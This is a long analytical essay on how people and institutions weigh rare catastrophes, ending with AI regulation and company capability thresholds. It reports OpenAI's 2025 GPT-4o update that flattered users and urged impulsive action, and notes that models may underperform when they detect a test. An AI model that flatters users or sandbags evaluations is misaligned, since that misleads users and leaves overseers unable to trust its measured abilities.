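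Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, note that Keeney's assumption of independent risks limits his result's relevance to real catastrophes, in which one event usually threatens many people. In the third row of the table, drawing lots avoids the conflict by giving Ann and Bob equal chances and ruling out a double death. But one of them still dies and the other lives, so people who want equal *outcomes* would have to choose the bottom row, the most catastrophic of the four.

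### What people choose in surveys

Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from surveys and choice experiments about deaths. In 13, most people accepted the more catastrophic option. Three found aversion to catastrophe, and three were mixed. The questions were hypothetical, mostly involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, and were usually put to Americans or Europeans.

The London Underground survey provides some of the clearest evidence because it asked about the comparison directly. In 1995, Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. 20% said the single accident was worse, while 67% said the separate accidents were. When asked where a safety budget should go, 23% chose large accidents. Slovic and his colleagues had found a similar preference among several hundred students, more than 70%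 of whom would rather reduce accidents that kill one person than accidents that kill 300, even though reducing the large ones would have lowered expected deaths by 10%.

The wording of the choice can reverse which option people prefer. In a problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. When the choice was between 400 certain deaths and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths, 78% chose the gamble. When the same options were described as saving 200 people for certain or having a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72% chose the certain option. James Druckman later described each option by both the deaths and the lives saved, and 43% chose the certain one.

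People have also given opposite answers to Keeney's comparison. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott tested it in a 1982 note, *Equity and Public Risk*. Of 118 people, 100 would sacrifice one unidentified person to save 99 others rather than expose all 100 to an independent 1% risk. When Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin asked the question again in 1988, 42 of 53 people preferred to share the risk.

Keller and Sarin also asked how to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. Equal doses would leave everyone with a 10% risk of death. Giving it all to the 50 northerners would leave them with a 5% risk and the southerners with 15%. All but one of the 53 respondents chose equal doses. Rheinberger and Treich count this as acceptance of catastrophe, because equal doses make the total number of deaths more variable. But both plans have ten expected deaths, and the standard deviation is only slightly higher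 for equal doses (3.00 versus 2.96). Respondents almost always chose the plan they also called fairer, so their answers are evidence of their views on fairness and only weak evidence of their views on catastrophes.

Attitudes toward large accidents also depend on the hazard. A 2006 study by Kenshi Itaoka and colleagues found strong aversion to catastrophic nuclear accidents. Rheinberger's own 2010 study of road accidents found an exponent of 0.84, so one accident that killed six people counted about as much as 4.5 accidents that killed one person each. His respondents held the authorities responsible for repeated small accidents but tended to regard large ones as bad luck. Public officials may also differ from the people they serve. In a small 1991 study, 22 senior French administrators were strongly averse to catastrophe. In a Swedish survey, about 40% of administrators would give priority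 to preventing large accidents and about 40% to preventing small ones, while the general public preferred to prevent small ones.

Political decisions can look more averse to large disasters than survey answers do. Lathrop (1981), in *Evaluating Technological Risk*, describes a plan for a liquefied gas terminal at Oxnard, California. A technical study found the site very safe but estimated that the worst credible accident could kill up to 70,000 people. That figure led to a requirement to build the terminal far from any city. A remote site also lowers the expected number of deaths, so the case does not show how much extra weight anyone gave to a large toll.

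Psychologists have found that people become less sensitive to each additional death as the total grows, so 1,000 deaths can feel less than ten times as bad as 100. For this reason, a survey in which most people accept catastrophes isn't a strong argument for ignoring them. Someone who thinks every life matters equally should correct for this tendency, which means treating 1,000 deaths as exactly ten times as bad as 100. The correction gives no reason to treat one large disaster as worse than the same number of deaths spread out.

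### Giving worse outcomes more weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak offers a way to be more cautious about the dam without claiming that deaths are worse when they happen together. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that rational people may differ in how much they care about bad outcomes compared with good ones. Her rule, *risk-weighted expected utility*, ranks the outcomes from worst, *x*₁, to best, *x*ₙ, and gives a gamble the value

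*u*(*x*₁) + the sum, for *k* from 2 to *n*, of *r*(*P*ₖ) × [*u*(*x*ₖ) − *u*(*x*ₖ₋₁)].

Here *u* measures how good an outcome is, and *P*ₖ is the chance of an outcome at least as good as *x*ₖ. The function *r* describes the person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*P*) = *P*, the rule is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might use *r*(*P*) = *P*², like the squaring rule in the discussion of precaution. With that function, and each death counted as −1, the dam's value is −1,000 + 0.999² × 1,000, or about −2. The cautious person therefore treats the dam as about as bad as two certain deaths, even though a death in a collapse counts the same as any other.

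This reverses the budget decision, because leaving the dam alone now counts as about 12 deaths, compared with ten for leaving the junctions alone. But Buchak also argues that people should evaluate a whole series of choices together, and that repetition makes attitudes to risk matter less. If the government evaluates 1,000 such choices together, leaving the dams alone counts as about 7,400 deaths under the squaring rule, compared with 10,000 for leaving the junctions alone, so it should repair the junctions. Her rule therefore favours extra caution mainly about dangers that society faces only once, such as drastic climate change.

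It also makes the right decision about one dam depend on which unrelated hazards the regulator includes in the calculation. Defenders of expected utility consider that irrational, but many people's choices show a similar pattern. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2024) gives a well-known example. People tend to prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also tend to prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options. Holding both preferences can be rational under Buchak's rule, but not under expected utility.

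The main objection for public policy is that the result depends on whether the government treats the risk as one gamble for the whole group or as a separate gamble for each person. Each of the 1,000 people below the dam has a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. Suppose another 1,000 people face unrelated risks of the same size. If the government applies the squaring rule to the total number of deaths, the dam counts as about 2.0 deaths and the unrelated risks as about 1.5. If it applies the rule to each person's risk and adds the results, both count as 2.0, because every person faces the same risk.

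Buchak argues for caution out of respect for the people at risk. Nobody knows how future people feel about risk, so she argues that policies affecting them should use the most cautious attitude a reasonable person could have. Mogensen replies that respect for individuals supports applying this rule to each person first, which gives the concentrated disaster no extra weight. A government could still apply the rule to the total, but it would need a different justification.

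Applying the rule to total welfare can also lead to conclusions that few people would accept. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew showed, in a simplified model, that a very cautious version of it could favour human extinction, because survival might go terribly wrong. Mogensen's alternative is hard to apply to the distant future, because decisions about climate change or extinction affect who will ever exist, and someone who exists under only some outcomes has no well-defined risk for the government to weigh.

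## Do institutions neglect rare harms unless rules single them out?

Someone who thinks 1,000 deaths in one disaster are as bad as 1,000 deaths in separate accidents can still want separate rules for disasters, because an institution may accept expected loss as the right measure and then fail to apply it. Sometimes the institution has a motive to neglect rare harms, as when limited liability leaves the largest losses to other people. But people also overlook rare harms that would fall on themselves.

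### Learning about risk from experience

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) asked 100 students in Israel to choose between gambles for small sums. Half read the odds. The others saw two unlabelled buttons, each of which showed one random outcome per press. They could press each button as often as they liked before choosing which to play for money.

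In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is an expected loss of 3.2. The certain loss was chosen by 64% of the students who read the odds and 28% of those who had learned by pressing the buttons. The gap between the groups averaged 36 percentage points across all six problems, and in every problem it was in the direction expected if people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight.

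Many of these students had hardly seen the rare event. They typically pressed the buttons about 15 times in total, seven or eight times per button, and a loss with a 10% chance of occurring on each try will not appear in seven tries 48% of the time. In the problem above, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than its odds implied chose the gamble, compared with six of the 13 who saw it at least as often as its odds implied.

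Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, reanalysed the data and concluded that unrepresentative samples explained almost the whole effect. They also repeated the experiment with 46 students, whose estimates of how often they had seen each outcome were typically off by only about 6 percentage points. This suggests that people judge the frequency of what they have seen quite well but rely on too small a sample.

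That explanation probably applies to institutions better than a theory about biased minds would. An official who serves for five years has a 95% chance of never seeing a once-in-100-years flood, however carefully they study those years. The explanation also suggests a simple remedy, telling people the odds. But the experiments differ greatly from decisions in a government ministry. Each point was worth two cents, and some of the "rare" events had a 20% chance of happening.

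### Why so few people insure against floods

Only 4% of US homeowners have flood insurance, according to federal figures in Michigan Public's *Flood risk is widespread in the U.S* (2025). In Kerr County, Texas, where a flood killed more than 90 people in July 2025, the share with federal cover was 2%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Few Texas Homeowners Hit by Extreme Rains Have Flood Insurance*. The national figure includes many people whose homes are unlikely to flood, but even in the area that Hurricane Harvey devastated in 2017, only 17% of homeowners had cover, according to *Insuring against catastrophic risks* (Kunreuther, Botzen and colleagues, 2018).

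People who do buy insurance often drop it. In *The Role of Insurance in Reducing Losses from Extreme Events*, Kunreuther (2015) reports that Americans took out 841,000 new federal flood policies in 2001. Only 49% were still in force after two years, and 20% after eight. Some customers had moved, but people stayed in a home for seven years on average, so moving can't explain why half the policies lapsed within two. Kunreuther thinks many customers treat insurance as an investment and feel they have wasted their premiums if they never make a claim.

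Kunreuther and a colleague ran an insurance experiment with 1,346 people in Florida. Each imagined owning a $100,000 house with a 1 in 25 chance each round of $50,000 in hurricane damage, and could buy full insurance for no more than the expected loss. Over ten rounds, 31% switched into or out of insurance at least once, although the odds never changed. Most uninsured people who were very unhappy after a loss bought insurance in the next round.

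In the same experiment, only 6% of participants stayed uninsured throughout, so about 63% must have bought cover in every round. That is a far higher share than in real flood zones, which suggests that people neglect a rare loss much less when they know the odds and are offered a fair price.

Disaster insurance can cost several times the expected loss because insurers must hold capital to back it, so some people are sensible to refuse it. Insurance Business' *Booming private flood insurance hasn't solved America's coverage crisis* cites a December 2025 study in which higher premiums substantially reduced the number of federal flood policies. But price doesn't fully explain why people go uninsured. Few homeowners bought federal flood insurance in its early years, even though the government heavily subsidised it for existing houses.

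A rule that singles out a rare harm can itself be neglected if nobody enforces it. In 1973, Congress made flood insurance compulsory for flood-zone homes with federally backed mortgages. After a flood in northern Vermont in 1998, officials found that 84% of homeowners in flood-prone areas had no flood insurance. The law had required 45% of those uninsured owners to buy it, according to *People Get Ready* in Issues in Science and Technology.

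### Whether voters reward preparedness

Governments employ people who know how likely disasters are, but politicians may gain little by acting on that knowledge. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in 3,141 US counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained about one vote for every $27,000 of relief spending. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and contingency planning, had no measurable effect on votes.

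Yet preparedness was very good value. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1% more on it over two election cycles, or about $6.7 million, reduced disaster damage in the next cycle by about 0.1%, or $49 million. That is a saving of roughly $7 for each dollar spent. Including later cycles raises the saving to about $15 for each dollar, assuming a 4% interest rate and measures that lose 6% of their effect each year.

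The $15 is an average over projects that governments chose to fund, and the next project would probably save less. But it would still be worthwhile unless it saved far less.

Another explanation for the voting result is that voters were rewarding cheques rather than ignoring the future. Relief won votes only when the government paid it directly to individuals, not when it went to shared work such as clearing debris. Preparedness money paid to individuals would test this explanation, but the estimate of its effect on votes is too imprecise to settle the matter.

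*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) presents evidence that voters care about preventing disasters. In its 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% wanted the reverse. When respondents rated imaginary governors, raising prevention spending increased support 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending did, even though the researchers told them the money came from higher taxes and cuts elsewhere. Voters also approved nine of the 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness that the researchers found (82%), compared with 75% of similar referendums on all subjects.

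These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the survey told people what the governor had done, whereas few voters hear about a levee that held. Morvan and Paty (2023), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, studied mayors and found the same pattern as Healy and Malhotra. Prevention plans softened the effect of disasters on municipal budgets, but voters didn't reward the mayors for them. Gilens and colleagues add that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than preparedness. If this account is right, politicians neglect preparedness because voters don't see it, and publicising it might help as much as a new rule.

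### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that developers had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together these changes weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

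OpenAI's GPT‑4o update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify flattery as the problem, and none of the tests before launch measured it. OpenAI relied on the favourable results and began the release on a Thursday. By Sunday it saw that something was wrong, and on Monday it started restoring the old version. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

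OpenAI noticed the flattery quickly, so it wasn't rare. Serious harm from it, such as encouraging someone in a crisis, was presumably rare, but the company published no count. The case is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI neglects rare events, and stronger evidence that users' approval can rise while an unmeasured harm gets worse.

The OpenAI case also shows that separate rules only cover the harms they name. OpenAI already had safety tests that could stop a launch, mostly for harm that malicious users might do, and it checked whether its most advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. These tests didn't cover flattery, so the ordinary process applied, where good average results were enough.

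OpenAI then promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when nobody can measure them precisely and user trials look good. That is sensible, but it can delay harmless updates. Most updates are probably fine, so most objections could be false alarms, as with a detector for signs of psychosis. Even if only 8% of objections were right, blocking every update the testers object to would be worthwhile as long as a bad release did more than about 12 times as much harm as a needless delay. OpenAI described a case in which the testers were right, but outsiders can't tell how often they have been wrong.

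### Overreaction after a disaster

Professionals can swing from ignoring a danger to exaggerating it. Before September 2001, Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of terrorism insurance, enough to cover one total loss every 6,000 years. Insurers had not analysed the risk, even though terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993. After the attacks, they offered the airport $150 million of cover for $6.9 million a year, more than 270 times the earlier price per dollar of cover. Kunreuther calculates that this would be a fair price if a total loss happened about once in 22 years. The insurers may not have thought a loss was that likely, since reinsurers had withdrawn and capital was scarce, which could also have raised the price.

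Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, estimated how many people died on US roads because they avoided flying after the September 11 attacks. He compared fatal crashes in the year after the attacks with the average for 1996 to 2000, adjusted for a slight increase earlier in 2001. He estimated that about 1,595 more people died than expected, six times the number of passengers killed on the four hijacked planes. Driving increased most on rural interstate highways, which is consistent with people driving instead of flying.

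Estimates of the extra road deaths after 9/11 depend on what researchers assume would have happened otherwise. For the last three months of 2001, Gigerenzer's method gives about 340. Sivak and Flannagan got 1,018 in *Consequences for road traffic fatalities of the reduction in flying* by projecting the trend from earlier that year. In *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009) got 327 a month, and as many as 2,300 in all. Fear of terrorism doesn't always lead to more road deaths. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months but didn't drive more, and Gigerenzer reports that fatal road accidents fell.

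Governments can add to the harm. Schneier (2013), in *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11*, quotes an estimate that delays from new airport security caused 500 or more extra road deaths a year by encouraging people to drive short distances instead of flying. The estimate doesn't account for any attacks that the security prevented. At 500 road deaths a year, the security would offset them by preventing one attack as deadly as those of September 2001 every six years.

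Special precautions are also hard to end. A passenger tried to detonate a bomb in his shoe in December 2001, and US airports made most passengers take their shoes off from 2006 until July 2025. Nobody destroyed an airliner with a shoe bomb in those years, but that would probably have been true whether the rule was essential or useless. A special unit for rare disasters has the same difficulty showing that it is still needed.

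An expiry date at least forces a review. Congress put one in its 2002 terrorism insurance law and changed some of the terms at each renewal. But deadlines can disrupt useful programmes. Federal flood insurance lapsed for 43 days in late 2025, affecting an estimated 1,300 home sales a day. Insurance Business counted 34 short-term extensions of the flood programme since the 2017 fiscal year.

Neglect and overreaction both seem to happen because people rely on recent events. The strongest practical argument for rules is therefore that they can keep attention steady. A rule adopted in a year without a disaster can keep some attention on a rare harm, but one written a month after a disaster may make the overreaction permanent.

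### Which safeguards work

Institutions have tried several ways to avoid neglecting rare harms. There is little evidence that these methods work, because directly testing a safeguard against a once-in-a-century loss would take centuries. Most of the existing evidence comes from more common harms or from single cases.

In 2006 Peter Pronovost and colleagues reported on a programme in Michigan's intensive care units. Staff followed a checklist when inserting a catheter into a large vein, and nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step. Within 18 months, average infections fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use. The study had no control group and the hospitals changed several things at once, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from letting nurses stop doctors.

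People may hesitate to use that power when harms are rarer. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the model would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency had the authority to ground the plane, but no rule required it to act on that estimate. It let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and grounded it only after a second crash in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

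**Mandatory stress scenarios** make a firm calculate a loss it might prefer to ignore. In 2009 US regulators tested the 19 largest banks against a severe recession and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in capital. This is good evidence that a test can change what banks do, but a bank can still fail from a risk the scenario omits. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed a European test in July 2011 and needed a rescue that October. The test's scenario did not include a default by Greece, whose debt Dexia held.

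Some statistical evidence favours independent risk officers. In a 2013 paper, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored large US banks on the strength and independence of their risk management, including the chief risk officer's status and pay. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and smaller extreme losses during it. But cautious banks may be more likely to appoint powerful risk officers, so giving a reckless bank the same structure might achieve much less.

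**Near-miss reporting** can reveal a danger before it kills anyone, provided the report reaches the right people. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching an airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting system for the whole industry. Flying has become much safer since then, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the reports.

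**Reclaimable pay** gives managers a reason to care about losses that appear after they have collected their bonuses. Lilian Chan and colleagues found that US companies that voluntarily adopted it had to correct their accounts less often afterwards. In a later paper, they found that managers partly switched to other ways of improving reported profits, such as cutting research spending. Both results concern accounting, where errors usually come to light within a few years.

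From 2015, British regulators required banks to be able to reclaim bonuses for at least seven years. A loss with a 1% chance per year has only about a 7% chance of occurring in that period, so a manager who ignored the risk would probably keep the money. The threat of losing pay would be stronger if the bank could reclaim it for breaking a risk limit, because an auditor can check that every year without waiting for a disaster.

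## How AI laws and company safety policies treat catastrophic risk

*Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, argued that proposed AI rules dealt mainly with immediate harms, such as biased lending decisions, and neglected rare disasters that could affect a whole society. Kolt doubted that companies would address these disasters on their own, because most of the harm would fall on others. California, New York and the European Union now have rules that cover catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI models.

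AI laws and company safety policies mostly require developers to assess catastrophic risk separately and report what they find. None of them sets a maximum probability of catastrophe or makes developers hold money in reserve for one. Developers write their own limits, and outside Europe they also decide when to stop.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). That bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

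AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law, which defines a *catastrophic risk* as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition would probably not cover an attack on a power grid by a criminal who used a model to help plan it but directed each step personally.

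The duties in California's AI safety law depend on the size of the model and the company, not on how dangerous the model is. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law?* puts the number of such companies at about five to eight. Each must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

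A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of its yearly revenue. The law does not prohibit releasing a dangerous model. It also gives companies a reason to make few commitments and keep them vague, since those are harder to break.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) does not include this ban. It uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and most of the duties in California's law, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident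 and raises the penalty for repeat violations to $3 million.

New York also gives a state office the power to write further rules. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with this office before operating a frontier model in the state. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, so it does not show that a model is safe, as a licence might.

### The European Union

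The EU's AI Act uses the term *systemic risk* for risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models that could significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition includes no number. ASIS International quotes the European Commission's examples, which include making biological weapons easier to develop and losing control of a model. According to the reference article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a model is classed as posing systemic risk if it took more than 10^25 calculations to train, a tenth of the US figure, and the Commission can add other models.

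Developers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies that sign it promise to set criteria for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to go ahead with a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The research centre CSET points out that companies choose the acceptable level themselves, but must choose it in advance and make it measurable. A company could still choose a bad standard, but it would find it harder to relax that standard after a disappointing test result.

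Under the Code, companies should also leave a safety margin in case tests have missed an ability or a safeguard fails. They may express a risk as ranges of probability and of damage in euros, or as a label such as "moderate". Labels make it much harder for outsiders to tell whether two companies accept the same level of risk.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and under its timetable the Commission could enforce them a year later. The Commission can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Of the three sets of rules, only the EU's gives an outside body the authority to stop a company from offering a model.

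### Capability thresholds in place of probabilities

AI companies' safety policies set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a known biological weapon, its developer would have to add protections against misuse and theft. Aviation regulators instead limit how often a catastrophic failure may happen. An AI company can test a model's abilities before release, but it has no record from which to calculate the probability of a catastrophe.

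*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes capability thresholds as a proxy for risk. The thresholds indicate whether harm is possible but often leave out circumstances that affect its likelihood, such as how many people would attempt it. For example, a model that anyone can download is much more dangerous than a copy that only the company's staff can use, even though both have the same capabilities.

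The table summarises the thresholds that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared in July 2026. Where a policy has two tiers for weapons or cyberattacks, the table shows only the lower one.

| Policy | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Faster AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.2 | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds | No threshold | Progress at double the expected rate, plausibly because of automation |
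| OpenAI, version 2 | Meaningful help for novices with known threats | Automated attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automated discovery and use of security flaws | A generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 | Enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Progress substantially faster than in the past |

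Words such as "significant" leave a lot to the company's judgment. Anthropic has a higher threshold for help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. In April 2026 it wrote that, on a literal reading, "many models already" gave significant help of this kind, but that this reading missed the risk it had in mind and it would probably revise the wording. OpenAI was more cautious about a similar doubt and applied its biological safeguards to GPT-5 without definitive evidence that the model had crossed OpenAI's threshold.

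The safeguards a model must have can depend more on its developer's policy than on its capabilities. Evaluators gave two models released in April 2026 ten attempts each at a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack twice, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it six times. OpenAI's policy required stronger safeguards for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so any precautions it took with the more capable model were voluntary.

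*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) scored 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A policy that combined the best provision for each criterion from across the 12 would have scored 54%.

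No company stated its tolerance for risk as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not state what probability of such harm it would accept. The companies also set no numerical targets for their safeguards, such as blocking 99% of attempts to get around them.

These scores measure written promises, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly. The reviewers work at SaferAI, whose staff helped develop the standard they used. Their score for Anthropic is based on an earlier version of its policy. But the finding about probabilities does not depend on how the reviewers weighted their criteria, and anyone can check it against the policies.

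### Anthropic's pause

The thresholds for faster AI research are unusual because they measure how fast AI is improving rather than a specific harm. Anterola and colleagues show that two of them represent the same amount of extra progress. A year at double the usual speed produces two years of progress, and three months at five times the usual speed produces 15 months, so each adds one extra year. They therefore propose a common threshold of five times the usual speed for at least three months.

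By this measure, Mythos Preview did not cross the line. It scored 16 points higher on an index of AI benchmarks than a model Anthropic had released 134 days earlier, a gain of about 44 points a year, or 2.7 times the earlier rate. That exceeds the doubling in Anthropic's own policy, but the policy's threshold also depends on how long the speed-up lasts and whether automated research is the likely cause.

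On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a filing for its share sale that it had met its own threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced further steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and would hold back general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for AI capabilities research.

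Anthropic's training delay is the clearest case so far of an AI company stopping before a disaster, but its effect may be small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Anthropic also made the decision itself and can reverse it, whereas an airline cannot decide when a grounded aircraft may fly again.

### Starting from expected harm

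In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung suggest that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, estimate which abilities would push risk above that level, and use those estimates to set capability thresholds. They still recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model, because estimates of AI risk are not yet reliable enough.

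Anterola and colleagues try to carry out the middle step. For each kind of attack, they calculate

expected harm per year = *N* × *P* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of attempts, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* is the harm from each success. They estimate how many extra attempts a model like Mythos Preview would lead to if anyone could use it online, and add up the results for ten kinds of cyberattack. The table shows three of them.

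| Kind of attack | Extra attempts a year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account theft | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 1.2 | 0.2% | $3 billion | $7 million |

The total for all ten is $67.9 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues call this figure illustrative, and most of the inputs are their own guesses. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and chose numbers for each kind of attack that added up to $500 billion. They also left out the help AI gives defenders.

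Even with perfect inputs, the total would be a poor measure of catastrophic risk. It counts one $3 billion infrastructure failure the same as 300,000 thefts of $10,000 each. About 73% of the total comes from phishing, fraud and other high-volume crime, while infrastructure attacks contribute about 0.01%. On these figures, AI would cause an extra $3 billion infrastructure failure about once in 420 years. If AI actually caused one every four years, the total would rise by only about 1%.

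The total is also a poor measure of the abilities that the thresholds are supposed to detect. By the same method, a model that never completed the simulated network attack would still add about $50 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues compare their results with the $1 billion figure in California's law, but they acknowledge that the law's figure applies to a single incident and theirs to a year of mostly small crimes. An F-N curve drawn in dollars instead of deaths would still show the grid failure.

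In the end, they propose a cyber threshold that does not depend on the dollar figure. A model would cross the lowest threshold if it could complete the whole network attack at a rate statistically distinguishable from zero. A single success is enough under the statistical test they chose, but failures are less informative. They list Claude Opus 4.6, which failed all ten attempts, as having a success rate below 5%, but ten failures rule out only rates above about 26%.

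### Why there is no figure for biological weapons

The same formula should work for biological attacks, with casualties in place of dollars. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection. An attacker must complete all of them, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, as in an event tree. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of producing a workable plan and a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing everything after that. A model that guaranteed a workable plan would only double the overall chance, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000. Help with the laboratory work could raise it much more.

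Nobody has good values to put into the formula for sophisticated biological attacks. These attacks are so rare that analysts cannot observe how often people attempt them, how often the attempts succeed or how many people die. Experts can estimate the chances at each stage, but they have no record to check their estimates against. Police and insurers, by contrast, see huge numbers of cyberattacks, so a wrong estimate of cyberattack risk will eventually conflict with the data.

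Tests of AI models do not provide a reliable estimate of biological risk. In Anthropic's trials, people who had help from Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on written laboratory protocols as people without it. The figure for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just below the warning threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Evaluators then judged the newer Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The trials were small, so these differences may be due to chance, and models may perform below their ability when they detect a test. A written protocol is also much easier to produce than a weapon. Anterola and colleagues therefore declined to give a figure for biology.

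### Marginal risk

Many developers assess *marginal risk*, the difference their own model makes compared with some baseline, instead of estimating total risk. This is reasonable because if a rival already offers an equally dangerous model to everyone, a company that holds back its own may not protect anyone.

Companies choose different baselines for measuring added risk. Ziosi and colleagues list human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models. If the baseline moves with each release, total risk can grow without anyone noticing. For example, if each new model raises the risk by 10% over the one before, every release looks like a modest change, but after ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times as high.

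Competition can have the same effect. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic both had clauses that let them take competitors' practices into account. Under the version of Anthropic's policy they reviewed, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer released a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards. If every company had such a clause, the least careful one could set the standard for all.

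A fixed baseline largely prevents later AI models from making a safety test easier to pass. OpenAI's biological threshold, for example, compares a model with the tools that were available in 2021. California's law also keeps other AI models out of the comparison. It excludes the risk from information that people can already find in much the same form, but only if the source is something like a public textbook rather than a general-purpose AI model such as a rival's chatbot.

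### Is 50 people the right number?

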